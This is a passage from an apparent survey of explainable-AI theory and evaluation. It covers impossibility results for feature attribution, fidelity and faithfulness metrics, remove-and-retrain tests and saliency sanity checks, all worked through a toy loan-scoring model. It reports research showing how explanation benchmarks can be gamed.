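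Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness result for the version of the Shapley value with a single baseline, and another for integrated gradients. The two sets of axioms differ in only one item. The Shapley version requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Integrated gradients requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. If a model cubes the sum of two features with values 5 and 1, and the baseline is zero, the total to divide is 216. Integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, and the Shapley version into 170 and 46. Few people have an opinion about which division is right, and even fewer would have one about the axiom that determines it.

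Other sets of axioms lead to other methods. *ESENSC* (2026) derives a rule from five axioms. When there are four or more features, SHAP fails only one of them, information parsimony. The rule is much faster to compute exactly than Shapley values, because the number of feature sets in Shapley's formula doubles with every added feature.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that when a model is nearly linear, any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the rule that unused features get zero must give nearly the same result as multiplying each feature's distance from the baseline by the model's sensitivity to it. Their alternative keeps linearity, which requires the attributions for a sum of models to be the sum of their attributions. They choose attributions for very simple models and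 add them to get attributions for more complex ones. One such choice credits each feature with the model's average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the others vary. On the loan table this gives 0.7 for income, 0.45 for the missed payment and 0.65 for the repayment, and the sum of these values has no useful meaning.

### One attribution, two behaviours

An attribution summarises a model's behaviour as one number per feature, so different models can have the same attributions. Suppose a second bank's model matches the loan table except in two rows. It gives 0.8 instead of 0.3 to a high income with an unrepaid missed payment, and 0.9 instead of 0.4 to a repayment alone, which could arise only through a clerical error. With the empty file as baseline, the two changes cancel out, and the applicant's Shapley values are still 0.367, −0.133 and 0.267. She therefore can't tell from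 the attributions which bank's model produced them, although without her repayment the first bank would refuse her and the second would approve her.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves more generally that, with three or more features, a model can change in a way that leaves its Shapley values the same but changes which order of adding features keeps the score highest along the way. The best order starts with income at the first bank and with repayment at the second. The paper attributes the problem to the linearity axiom.

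Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger result about questions people often use attributions to answer. For example, would a slightly higher income raise the score, or would it make no difference? Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Here linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem makes two assumptions:

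1. The baseline includes values outside the range the question is about, such as incomes far from the applicant's.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

Under these assumptions, no rule for answering the question from the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. More precisely, a rule's guaranteed true positive rate can't exceed its worst-case false positive rate.

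The proof constructs two models. Suppose the score in each depends only on income and is 0.7 at the applicant's income. Completeness and linearity require the attribution for income to be 0.7 minus the average score over the baseline. Near the applicant's income, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other, but the scores at distant incomes are chosen so that the average is 0.5 in both. Income therefore gets an attribution of 0.2 in both models, so a reader can't tell from the attribution whether a higher income would raise or lower the score.

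This is a worst-case result, and real training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effects of small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only near the input sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method performed close to random guessing on images.

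The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear. It also doesn't cover the gradient, the model's rate of change at the input, which reliably describes the effect of small enough changes. It is also still possible to test a model by running it on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. The estimate assumes a known limit on how fast the model's output can change.

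*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises another objection, that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision, and it proves that the misranking can occur in models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In the loan model, the applicant's income and repayment together guarantee approval, so the missed payment is irrelevant. If approval counts as 1, refusal as 0, and removed features take all their possible values equally often, the missed payment still gets a Shapley value of −0.083, though it correctly ranks below income and repayment. Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer, because a feature that belongs to no minimal guarantee for this application can still change the chance of approval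 in others.

### Recourse against stability

A rejected applicant may want recourse, meaning a change she could make to get a better decision. It also seems fair that nearly identical applicants should get similar advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no attribution method can achieve both. Under the paper's definitions, an attribution provides recourse if it points towards a change the person can make that would improve the outcome enough, and it is robust if it varies continuously with the input, which is a mathematical version of stability.

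One example is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the face and the background differ enough in brightness. Suppose the squared difference must be at least 1, and a user can change the background by at most 1.2. If the background is 0.5 darker than the face, she has to darken it, because lightening it enough would take a change of 1.5. If it is 0.5 lighter, she has to lighten it. The attribution to background brightness must therefore be negative in the first case and positive in the second. A continuous attribution would pass through zero somewhere in between, where it would give her no direction even though she could still fix the picture, so any attribution that always provides recourse here must be discontinuous.

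The theorem guarantees that such a model exists for very general kinds of goal, and the example shows that the model can be simple. Neither shows that every model has the problem. Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse and robustness are compatible if the inputs with acceptable outcomes form a convex set, so that each input has a single nearest acceptable one. They also suggest listing every direction of change that would work instead of choosing one. A user whose background matches her face would then learn that she can either lighten or darken the background.

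### No approximation is best everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, all approximate the model near one input with a weighted sum of the features. The methods differ in which altered inputs they count as nearby and how they measure error.

For the loan model, the sum −0.2 + 0.4A + 0.1B + 0.6C matches the model's score for the applicant's file and for every file that lacks exactly one of her features, but it gives the empty file −0.2 instead of 0.4. The sum 0.4 + 0.4A − 0.3B matches the model's score for the empty file and for every file with only one feature, but it gives the applicant 0.5 instead of 0.9.

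Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem: if a model is more complicated than its explanation, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must do badly in another. They find the input where the explanation is furthest from the model and build a neighbourhood around it. The error there is at least as large as the worst error of the best possible simple model. For weighted sums on the loan table, that error is at least 0.15. Among applicants with high incomes, a weighted sum's outputs for "both other features" and "neither" must add up to the same total as its outputs for "missed payment only" and "repayment only". The loan model's totals are 1.7 and 1.1, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 0.6, an average of at least 0.15 each.

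The theorem doesn't apply when the model is a weighted sum, because one explanation can then be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this exception to set a minimum test, in which a method is given a simple model and should recover it exactly. The theorem also doesn't show how often anyone will care about the neighbourhood where an explanation does badly. If the applicant only wants to know what would happen if she lost one feature, the first sum gives her the exact answer.

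Similar limits hold for other ways of simplifying a model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, though an explanation that covers only a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than one that covers them all. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives minimum errors for predicting the effect of deleting or inserting features from their attributions, even for some models that are just short polynomials.

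### Rankings that survive retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features that carry nearly the same information can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it follows each model's attributions, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it decides the order of every pair of features. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether attributions add up. An applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio, for example, carry nearly the same information, and retraining a model from a different random start can change which of the two it relies on more.

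The proof is a few lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. If income gets more credit in one trained model and the debt ratio gets more in another, a complete ranking must still put one of the two features first. A stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable contradicts one model's attributions. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over many retrained models and reporting a tie between interchangeable features, which means the ranking is no longer complete.

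This is good advice for a scientist who wants to know which features predict loan default in general. The conflict is less serious for a bank explaining why it refused one loan, because the explanation only has to be faithful to the model the bank used.

### What a reader must already know

Most of these theorems depend on how complicated the model is allowed to be. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study this dependence in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models a reader considers possible, then keep only those that give the known prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the remaining models enough to rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if the tree must be shallow. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative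 for smooth functions in general, but become informative when there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

If the loan model were a weighted sum, the applicant could work out the whole table from its base score of 0.4 and her three Shapley values. Assuming this, she would calculate a score of 0.4 + 0.367 − 0.133, or about 0.63, without the repayment, which would still get her the loan. The model actually gives her 0.3. Her Shapley values are correct, but her calculation is wrong because the model is not a weighted sum. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying extra information with an explanation, such as how stable the model's decisions are.

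### Choosing what to give up

A proof can show whether two criteria conflict, but not which one to keep if they do. Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness when it conflicts with recourse, because recourse is the purpose of the explanation. That reason is sensible, but it is based on what applicants need rather than on the theorem.

Completeness, too, suits some questions and not others. If a bank wants to divide the whole 0.5 gap between the applicant and an empty file among her features, the attributions must sum to 0.5, as completeness requires. If she wants to know how far her score would fall without repayment in her file, the answer is 0.6. Hiding one feature at a time gives that answer, though the method fails completeness. Her Shapley value for repayment, 0.267, satisfies completeness but doesn't answer her question. Shanklin and colleagues reach a related conclusion about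 a US bank's proposal to use Shapley values to choose reasons for loan refusals. They find that the method's mathematical properties don't justify some of the choices in the procedure.

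## Measuring fidelity and faithfulness by changing the input

Anyone who can run the loan model can check an explanation without relying on axioms, by changing the applicant's file and looking at the model's new score. Most measures of fidelity and faithfulness repeat this kind of check many times and combine the results into a single number.

### How well a surrogate imitates the model

A surrogate is itself a model, so researchers can run it alongside the original and compare the outputs. For decisions, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree. For scores, a common measure is

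R² = 1 − Σ [f(z) − g(z)]² / Σ [f(z) − m]²,

where f is the model, g is the surrogate, m is the model's average score, and the sums run over the test inputs z. A perfect match gives 1, and a surrogate that always returns the average gives 0. The weighted sum 0.3 + 0.35A − 0.15B + 0.25C agrees with the loan model on all eight decisions, but its R² is only 0.75.

LIME, a popular method from 2016, builds a surrogate for a single input. It makes altered copies of the input, runs the model f on each copy z, and fits a weighted sum g that minimises Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]². The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. If each feature removed from the applicant's file divides a copy's weight by ten, the best sum is −0.07 + 0.38A + 0.05B + 0.53C.

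| Surrogate | R², all rows count equally | R², rows near the applicant count more |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to all rows equally | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Fitted near the applicant | 0.15 | 0.93 |

The local surrogate gives the missed payment a small positive coefficient, which is correct for this applicant. But if each removed feature only halved a copy's weight in the fit, the coefficient would be −0.08. A local fidelity score therefore means little unless the researchers state which inputs they counted as near.

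Even a perfect match doesn't show that a surrogate uses the same features as the model. Suppose every applicant with a high income at this bank also has a company pension, and no other applicant does. A surrogate that uses the pension instead of the income would match the model on every applicant, although the model isn't given any information about pensions. To expose the difference, a tester would have to try a file with a pension and a low income, and this bank has no such applicants.

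### Jacovi and Goldberg's account of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process". They want researchers to test it separately from plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

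Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human opinion from tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also exclude comparisons with reasons that people have marked as correct, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show the wrong reasons behind it. Nor do they count it as evidence of faithfulness when an explanation helps users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the predictions without learning how the model made them.

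Nobody had defined a model's "reasoning process" precisely, so Jacovi and Goldberg looked for the assumptions behind existing tests. They found three:

1. The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
2. The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
3. The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

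Tests of surrogate fidelity rely on the model assumption, stability tests on the prediction assumption, and tests that delete features on the linearity assumption. All three assumptions fail for the loan model. The surrogate that uses pensions makes the same decisions as the model on different grounds. Deleting the missed payment from the applicant's file barely changes her score, but it makes the repayment irrelevant. The contributions of the missed payment and the repayment are therefore not independent. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers have relied on these assumptions but do not judge their merits.

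They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or region of inputs.

### Keeping or deleting the stated reasons

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models by Jay DeYoung and colleagues, introduced two graded measures for rationales. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output in question and R the rationale. Then

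sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the model should reach nearly the same score from the rationale alone. It has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it should lower the score a lot. For the loan applicant, who scores 0.9, the measures give:

| Rationale | Score with only this | Score without it | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
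|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Missed payment | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Repayment | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Income and repayment | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the rationale can name only one feature, income does better on sufficiency but repayment does better on comprehensiveness. Measurement error can't explain the disagreement, because every number comes directly from the table of scores. A rationale that names both features does at least as well on each measure, but longer rationales usually have an advantage, so a fair comparison holds the length fixed or averages over the same set of lengths.

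Researchers still use both measures, though not always in the same form. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies language models with some attention layers removed, computes them for the top 10% to 50% of the words and word fragments in the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ignores the model's confidence and checks only whether its prediction changes. It also scores sufficiency so that higher is better. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) keeps the original direction, in which lower is better, so the two papers' sufficiency scores can't be compared directly. It also uses "sensitivity" as its main name for comprehensiveness.

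### Testing the numbers in an attribution

An attribution gives each feature a number, so a test can check whether the numbers predict what the model does. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and others proposed in 2019, is the average squared error of these predictions:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here φ is the attribution, I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, and φ·I is how far the attribution predicts the score will fall. Lower values of the measure are better.

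Faithfulness correlation, from Umang Bhatt and others, asks only for proportional numbers. The tester repeatedly picks a random set S of a fixed size, replaces those features with baseline values, and computes

faithfulness correlation = corr(Σ φᵢ over i in S, s(x) − s(x without S)).

Doubling every attribution leaves this correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity.

Both measures depend on what the tester removes. The table below compares two attributions for the loan applicant, with an empty file as the baseline. Hiding one feature at a time gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, and the Shapley values are 0.367, −0.133 and 0.267.

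| Test | Hiding one feature at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one feature | 0 | 0.06 |
| Infidelity, removing all three | 0.36 | 0 |
| Faithfulness correlation, sets of one | 1 | 0.83 |
| Faithfulness correlation, sets of two | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The number of features a researcher chooses to remove at once largely determines which explanation method scores best. Hiding one feature at a time scores best when the test also removes features one at a time, and Shapley values score best when the test removes several together.

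Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of the features. For a deletion curve, the tester removes features from the most important to the least and records the score after each step. A good order makes the score fall early, so the area under the curve should be small. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so the area should be large. A close relative of the deletion curve, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drops in the score:

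AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] Σ [s(x) − s(xₖ)], for k from 0 to L,

where xₖ is the input after k removals.

Deleting repayment first and income second takes the applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1 and finally 0.4, an average of 0.425. Deleting income first gives an average of 0.475, so the order that starts with repayment does better on deletion. The order that starts with income does better on insertion, with an average score of 0.725 against 0.625. The two curves rank the orders differently for the same reason that comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. Adding income to an empty file raises the score more than adding repayment, but removing repayment from a full file lowers it more than removing income.

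### Files that could not exist

Repayment did badly on sufficiency because the model gives a score of only 0.4 to a file that contains only a repayment, and no real applicant could have such a file. If the bank raised the score for that file to 0.9, no real applicant's score would change, but the sufficiency of naming the repayment would improve from 0.5 to a perfect 0.

A model has learned little about photographs with most of their pixels blacked out, or film reviews cut down to a few scattered words, so its score may fall because the input looks strange and not because it has lost important information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a constant colour, and the accuracy of an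 image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy was still 63.53%, so most of the fall had come from the strangeness of the images.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a developer could exploit this weakness. They trained a detector to distinguish original texts, rationales on their own, and texts with the rationale deleted. Their system passed original texts to the ordinary model, so the predictions and explanations stayed the same. For the other two kinds of text, it returned whatever confidence would improve the scores.

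On film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness score of one explanation method from 0.18 to 0.89. It raised the score of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best genuine method scored without it. Hsia and colleagues conclude that these metrics are not fit to guide research on explanations.

### Retraining, better replacements and fine-tuning

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They took the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest in each training and test image and replaced them with the average colour. They then trained a new network on the damaged images and measured its accuracy. If the method had found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

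They first checked ROAR on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which carried any information. One ranking put those four last, the worst possible order. It looked good without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly as useless features were removed, but with retraining accuracy held steady until the informative features were removed too. In the large experiments with photographs, three basic methods, including integrated gradients, did no better on ROAR than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the attributions of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

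Retraining lets the model learn from damaged images, but it also changes the model being tested. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and applicants' debt ratios carry the same information. A model retrained without income could use the debt ratio instead and be just as accurate, so ROAR would suggest that the original model hadn't relied on income. Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not drop until every copy of duplicated information is removed, so they measure it at several levels of removal. ROAR also scores an explanation method as a whole, so it can't show whether one applicant's explanation is faithful.

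The shape of the missing area can also reveal the answer. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, the new network can learn to recognise a bird-shaped hole. Yao Rong and others identified this leak in 2022 and proposed a test called ROAD, which fills each hole with estimates from the surrounding pixels. ROAD needs no retraining, and *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) reports that it avoids 99% of the computation.

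Better replacements did not remove every bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image. This can't add information about the model, but in results they presented at a workshop in 2026, two ways of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78.

The likely cause is that blurring makes the removed pixels clump together. Song and colleagues showed this effect on bird photographs by removing half of each image. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a rectangle. Neither pattern depended on the model, so a method may get a better ROAR score only because it highlights larger clumps of pixels.

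A more recent repair, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, so that it learns to cope with missing features. The test then removes only a random portion of the explanation, and never more than was missing in training. Because the training masks don't depend on any explanation method, they can't leak which features a method chose, and the same copy can be used to test every method.

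To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to attribution maps from established methods, so that they knew the correct ranking of the maps in advance. Scores could range from −1 for the correct ranking to 1 for the reverse. In one of the harder experiments, ordinary removal scored 0.81, ROAR 0.99 and F-Fidelity −0.60. In several others, F-Fidelity scored −1. F-Fidelity is a clear improvement, but the test depends on the original maps being good, and the metric measures faithfulness to the fine-tuned copy.

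Training on incomplete inputs doesn't prevent every way of gaming the evaluation either. Hsia and colleagues examined EVAL-X, which scores highlighted text using a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs. They found that highlights could get optimal scores merely by encoding the prediction. A crude method could do this by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

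### How far the metrics agree

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human subjects and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, which cover faithfulness and other criteria. For faithfulness alone, a developer can choose among many metrics, and different choices can lead to different conclusions.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether faithfulness metrics rank attribution methods in a similar order from one image to the next, as a reliable metric usually should. They borrowed this approach from psychology, where researchers check whether different tests of the same trait give consistent results. They used an image classifier, 10,000 small photographs, four attribution methods and an edge detector. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and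 0 for random ones, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector.

The metrics also ranked the methods differently. SHAP and a method based on gradients did best when Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most important pixels first. When they deleted the least important first, the edge detector was among the best, although it uses no information about the classifier. This is partly because edge detectors give low ranks to large areas of a single colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour destroys little information. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average also changed some of the methods' rankings.

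Scores from the two deletion orders were correlated across images, by up to 0.77. When deleting the important pixels greatly reduced the model's confidence, deleting the unimportant ones often did too. This suggests that the scores partly measure how easily the model loses confidence on a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as an example of what can go wrong, not as a general law.

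In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested the metrics on decision trees, whose workings can be read directly. The trees processed images of simple shapes, first on black backgrounds and then on textured ones. Deleting pixels by turning them black produces stranger images when the background is textured.

| Metric | Value they expected | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
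|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate (one region at a time) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (a form of AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a true explanation need not score 1. Region perturbation measures how far the output falls, and even the best possible order for the loan applicant scores only 0.475. Their explanations also weighted each pixel by how well it had split the training data, which may differ from its effect on a particular output. Three of the four metrics did worse on textured backgrounds, which is stronger evidence that they are unreliable.

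### The faithfulness functional

Shanklin and colleagues offer a different account of the disagreement. They rewrite the metrics in one general form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν.

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score. The form has three parts:

- The comparisons, ν, determine which altered inputs the tester tries. Each comparison ω supplies one altered input, x′.
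- The assessment, ℓ, gives a value to the model's response, such as the fall from s(x) to s(x′).
- The aggregation, 𝒜, combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

To measure the comprehensiveness of an explanation that names the repayment, for example, the tester compares the model's output on the applicant's file with its output on the same file without the repayment. The difference is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is also the average because there is only one comparison.

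Shanklin and colleagues impose four conditions so that the parts stay distinct. The tester can't use the model's scores to pick the comparisons. The assessment can use the model only through the scores of the original and altered inputs. The aggregation can depend only on the assessments, and raising a single-number assessment can't lower the total. Finally, the explanation must affect the comparisons or the assessment. A rebuilt metric must also rank explanations exactly as the original does. Eight metrics pass:

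| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | a small squared error in the predicted change | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | score drops that track total attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale deleted | a large drop | mean (one comparison) |
| AOPC | top-ranked features altered | large drops | mean |
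| Prediction gap on important features | noise added to top-ranked features | large changes in either direction | mean |
| Sufficiency | everything but the rationale deleted | a score that stays high | mean (one comparison) |
| Insertion | top-ranked features restored to a blurred input | high scores | mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | noise added to the other features | small changes in either direction | mean |

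ROAR doesn't fit the form, because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. Their example has four yes-or-no features and three attributions. One attribution has the best infidelity (0, against 25.5 and 28), another the best sufficiency (13, against 14 and 19), and the third the best comprehensiveness (19, against 14 and 15). Adding a feature never lowers the score in their model, so the reversals don't depend on an oddity like the loan model's, where a missed payment hurts some applicants and helps others.

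Such disagreement could arise because people have different ideas of what faithfulness is, make the same idea precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics they rebuilt differ mainly in how they make a shared idea precise. All eight check an explanation against the model's scores, so they have a common standard of accuracy. But they define different quantities, so better measurement wouldn't make their results match.

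Shanklin and colleagues also argue, independently of the eight metrics, that nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing what it means, and that a rationale or an attribution doesn't make this clear. The one-word rationale "income" could mean that the applicant's income was nearly enough for her score, which is true, since income alone gives 0.8. It could also mean that her score depended on her income, which is true to a lesser degree, since the rest of her file gives 0.5. An attribution could be a forecast of score changes, a ranking, or a way of choosing the top few features. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that is "incompletely specified", and that the rest has to be specified according to the explanation's purpose. They try this out on the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit.

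### Different targets or bad measurements

Tomsett and colleagues concluded that their metrics were not measuring the same underlying concept. Shanklin and colleagues can agree that the quantities differ and still regard them as versions of one requirement. The second view fits sufficiency and comprehensiveness well in the loan model. Both measures provide true facts about the applicant's score, so the conflict between them isn't a problem for someone who knows which fact she needs.

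But the eight metrics share a standard of accuracy partly because the conditions allow an assessment to use only the model's scores, which excludes any metric based on the model's internals. Two networks that reach identical scores by different steps would get identical marks for the same explanation on every metric in the table. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to the reasoning process, and a researcher who takes that to mean the network's internal steps seems to have a rival idea of faithfulness rather than another version of the same one. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such a rival is possible and limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

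The functional also doesn't separate good tests from bad ones, since the inflated comprehensiveness of 0.89 fits the form as well as the uninflated 0.18. In a sense the inflated figure is correct, because deleting the highlighted words sharply lowers the doctored system's confidence. The mistake is to treat this as evidence about complete reviews, which the system handles exactly as before. The functional helps to locate the mistake in the choice of comparisons, but Hsia and colleagues had to discover it by experiment.

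Some of the disagreement looks like measurement error. Someone who reads a heatmap wants to know which parts of a photograph mattered, and probably has no view on whether the tester should replace pixels with average or random colours. If that choice changes which of two methods scores higher, the result is weak evidence for either. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement belongs to the definition or to the measurement. The answer seems to depend on whether anyone can justify the choice. A lender can justify comparing an applicant with someone who only just qualified, but replacing pixels with a particular shade of grey seems hard to justify.

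Tomsett and colleagues advise people who develop attribution methods to use several metrics and to look for the sources of unreliability. That is safer than relying on one metric, but readers given a list of scores must still work out what each metric tested. For a model as small as the bank's, it would be clearer to report the altered scores directly. The applicant would score 0.8 with only her income on file and 0.3 without her repayment, and she can see what was changed to get each score.

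## Testing correctness where the right answer is known

Because nobody has a complete table of scores for a network that classifies photographs, researchers build a model or dataset so that they know what the model relies on, then check whether the explanation identifies it. They test accounts of a network's internal mechanisms in the same way, using known circuits, and test self-explanations by planting hints in prompts.

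Some evaluations use human annotations as the right answer instead. A doctor might outline a tumour on a scan, and an explanation would score well if it highlighted the same area. This measures how plausible the explanation is to people. If the model relies on a timestamp in the corner of the scan, the correct explanation highlights the timestamp and scores badly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model can also predict well from clues no annotator would mark, such as quirks of grammar.

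### Scrambling the model

An explanation should at least depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this for saliency maps, which are attributions for images displayed as heatmaps. The equivalent test for the loan model would be to shuffle the eight scores among the eight rows and explain the applicant's result again. A method that returned 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 after every shuffle could not be using the scores.

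Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

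Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. It traces the output back through the network, discarding negative values on the way. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps, also failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization, but the signs of the attributions became random almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the image can remain visible even when the gradients are noise.

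Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of comparing maps from a trained and a random network depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for the random network may too. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image showed two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop and plain gradients highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Guided Backprop therefore passed the test, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test, when done carefully, is too weak to choose between methods.

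Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test also scores maps wrongly. Maps of pure noise get excellent scores because two of them have nothing in common. When only the later layers are random, a correct map should keep some of its structure, because if the earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the later layers can't either. In their experiments, Guided Backprop did worse than plain gradients on this test but better at predicting how the output changed when they covered parts of the image.

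The verdict can also depend on how one measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares maps for 28 images before and after randomising every weight. The maps from its own method were almost identical by cosine similarity (0.963), but their rankings of the parts of the image were weakly negatively correlated (−0.163), and the top tenth of each map overlapped about as much as expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, the usual measure of visual similarity, because of the objections from Binder and colleagues.

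Researchers still find explanation methods whose output barely changes when a network's weights are randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps that one of its own methods, SplitLRP, produced before and after the last three layers of a network were randomised. Some similarity was expected because the earlier layers were intact, but hardly that much. A method whose maps never change, whatever the network and the task, can't be showing what the network learned. Passing a randomisation check is much less informative than failing one, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not sufficient.

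### Planting a shortcut

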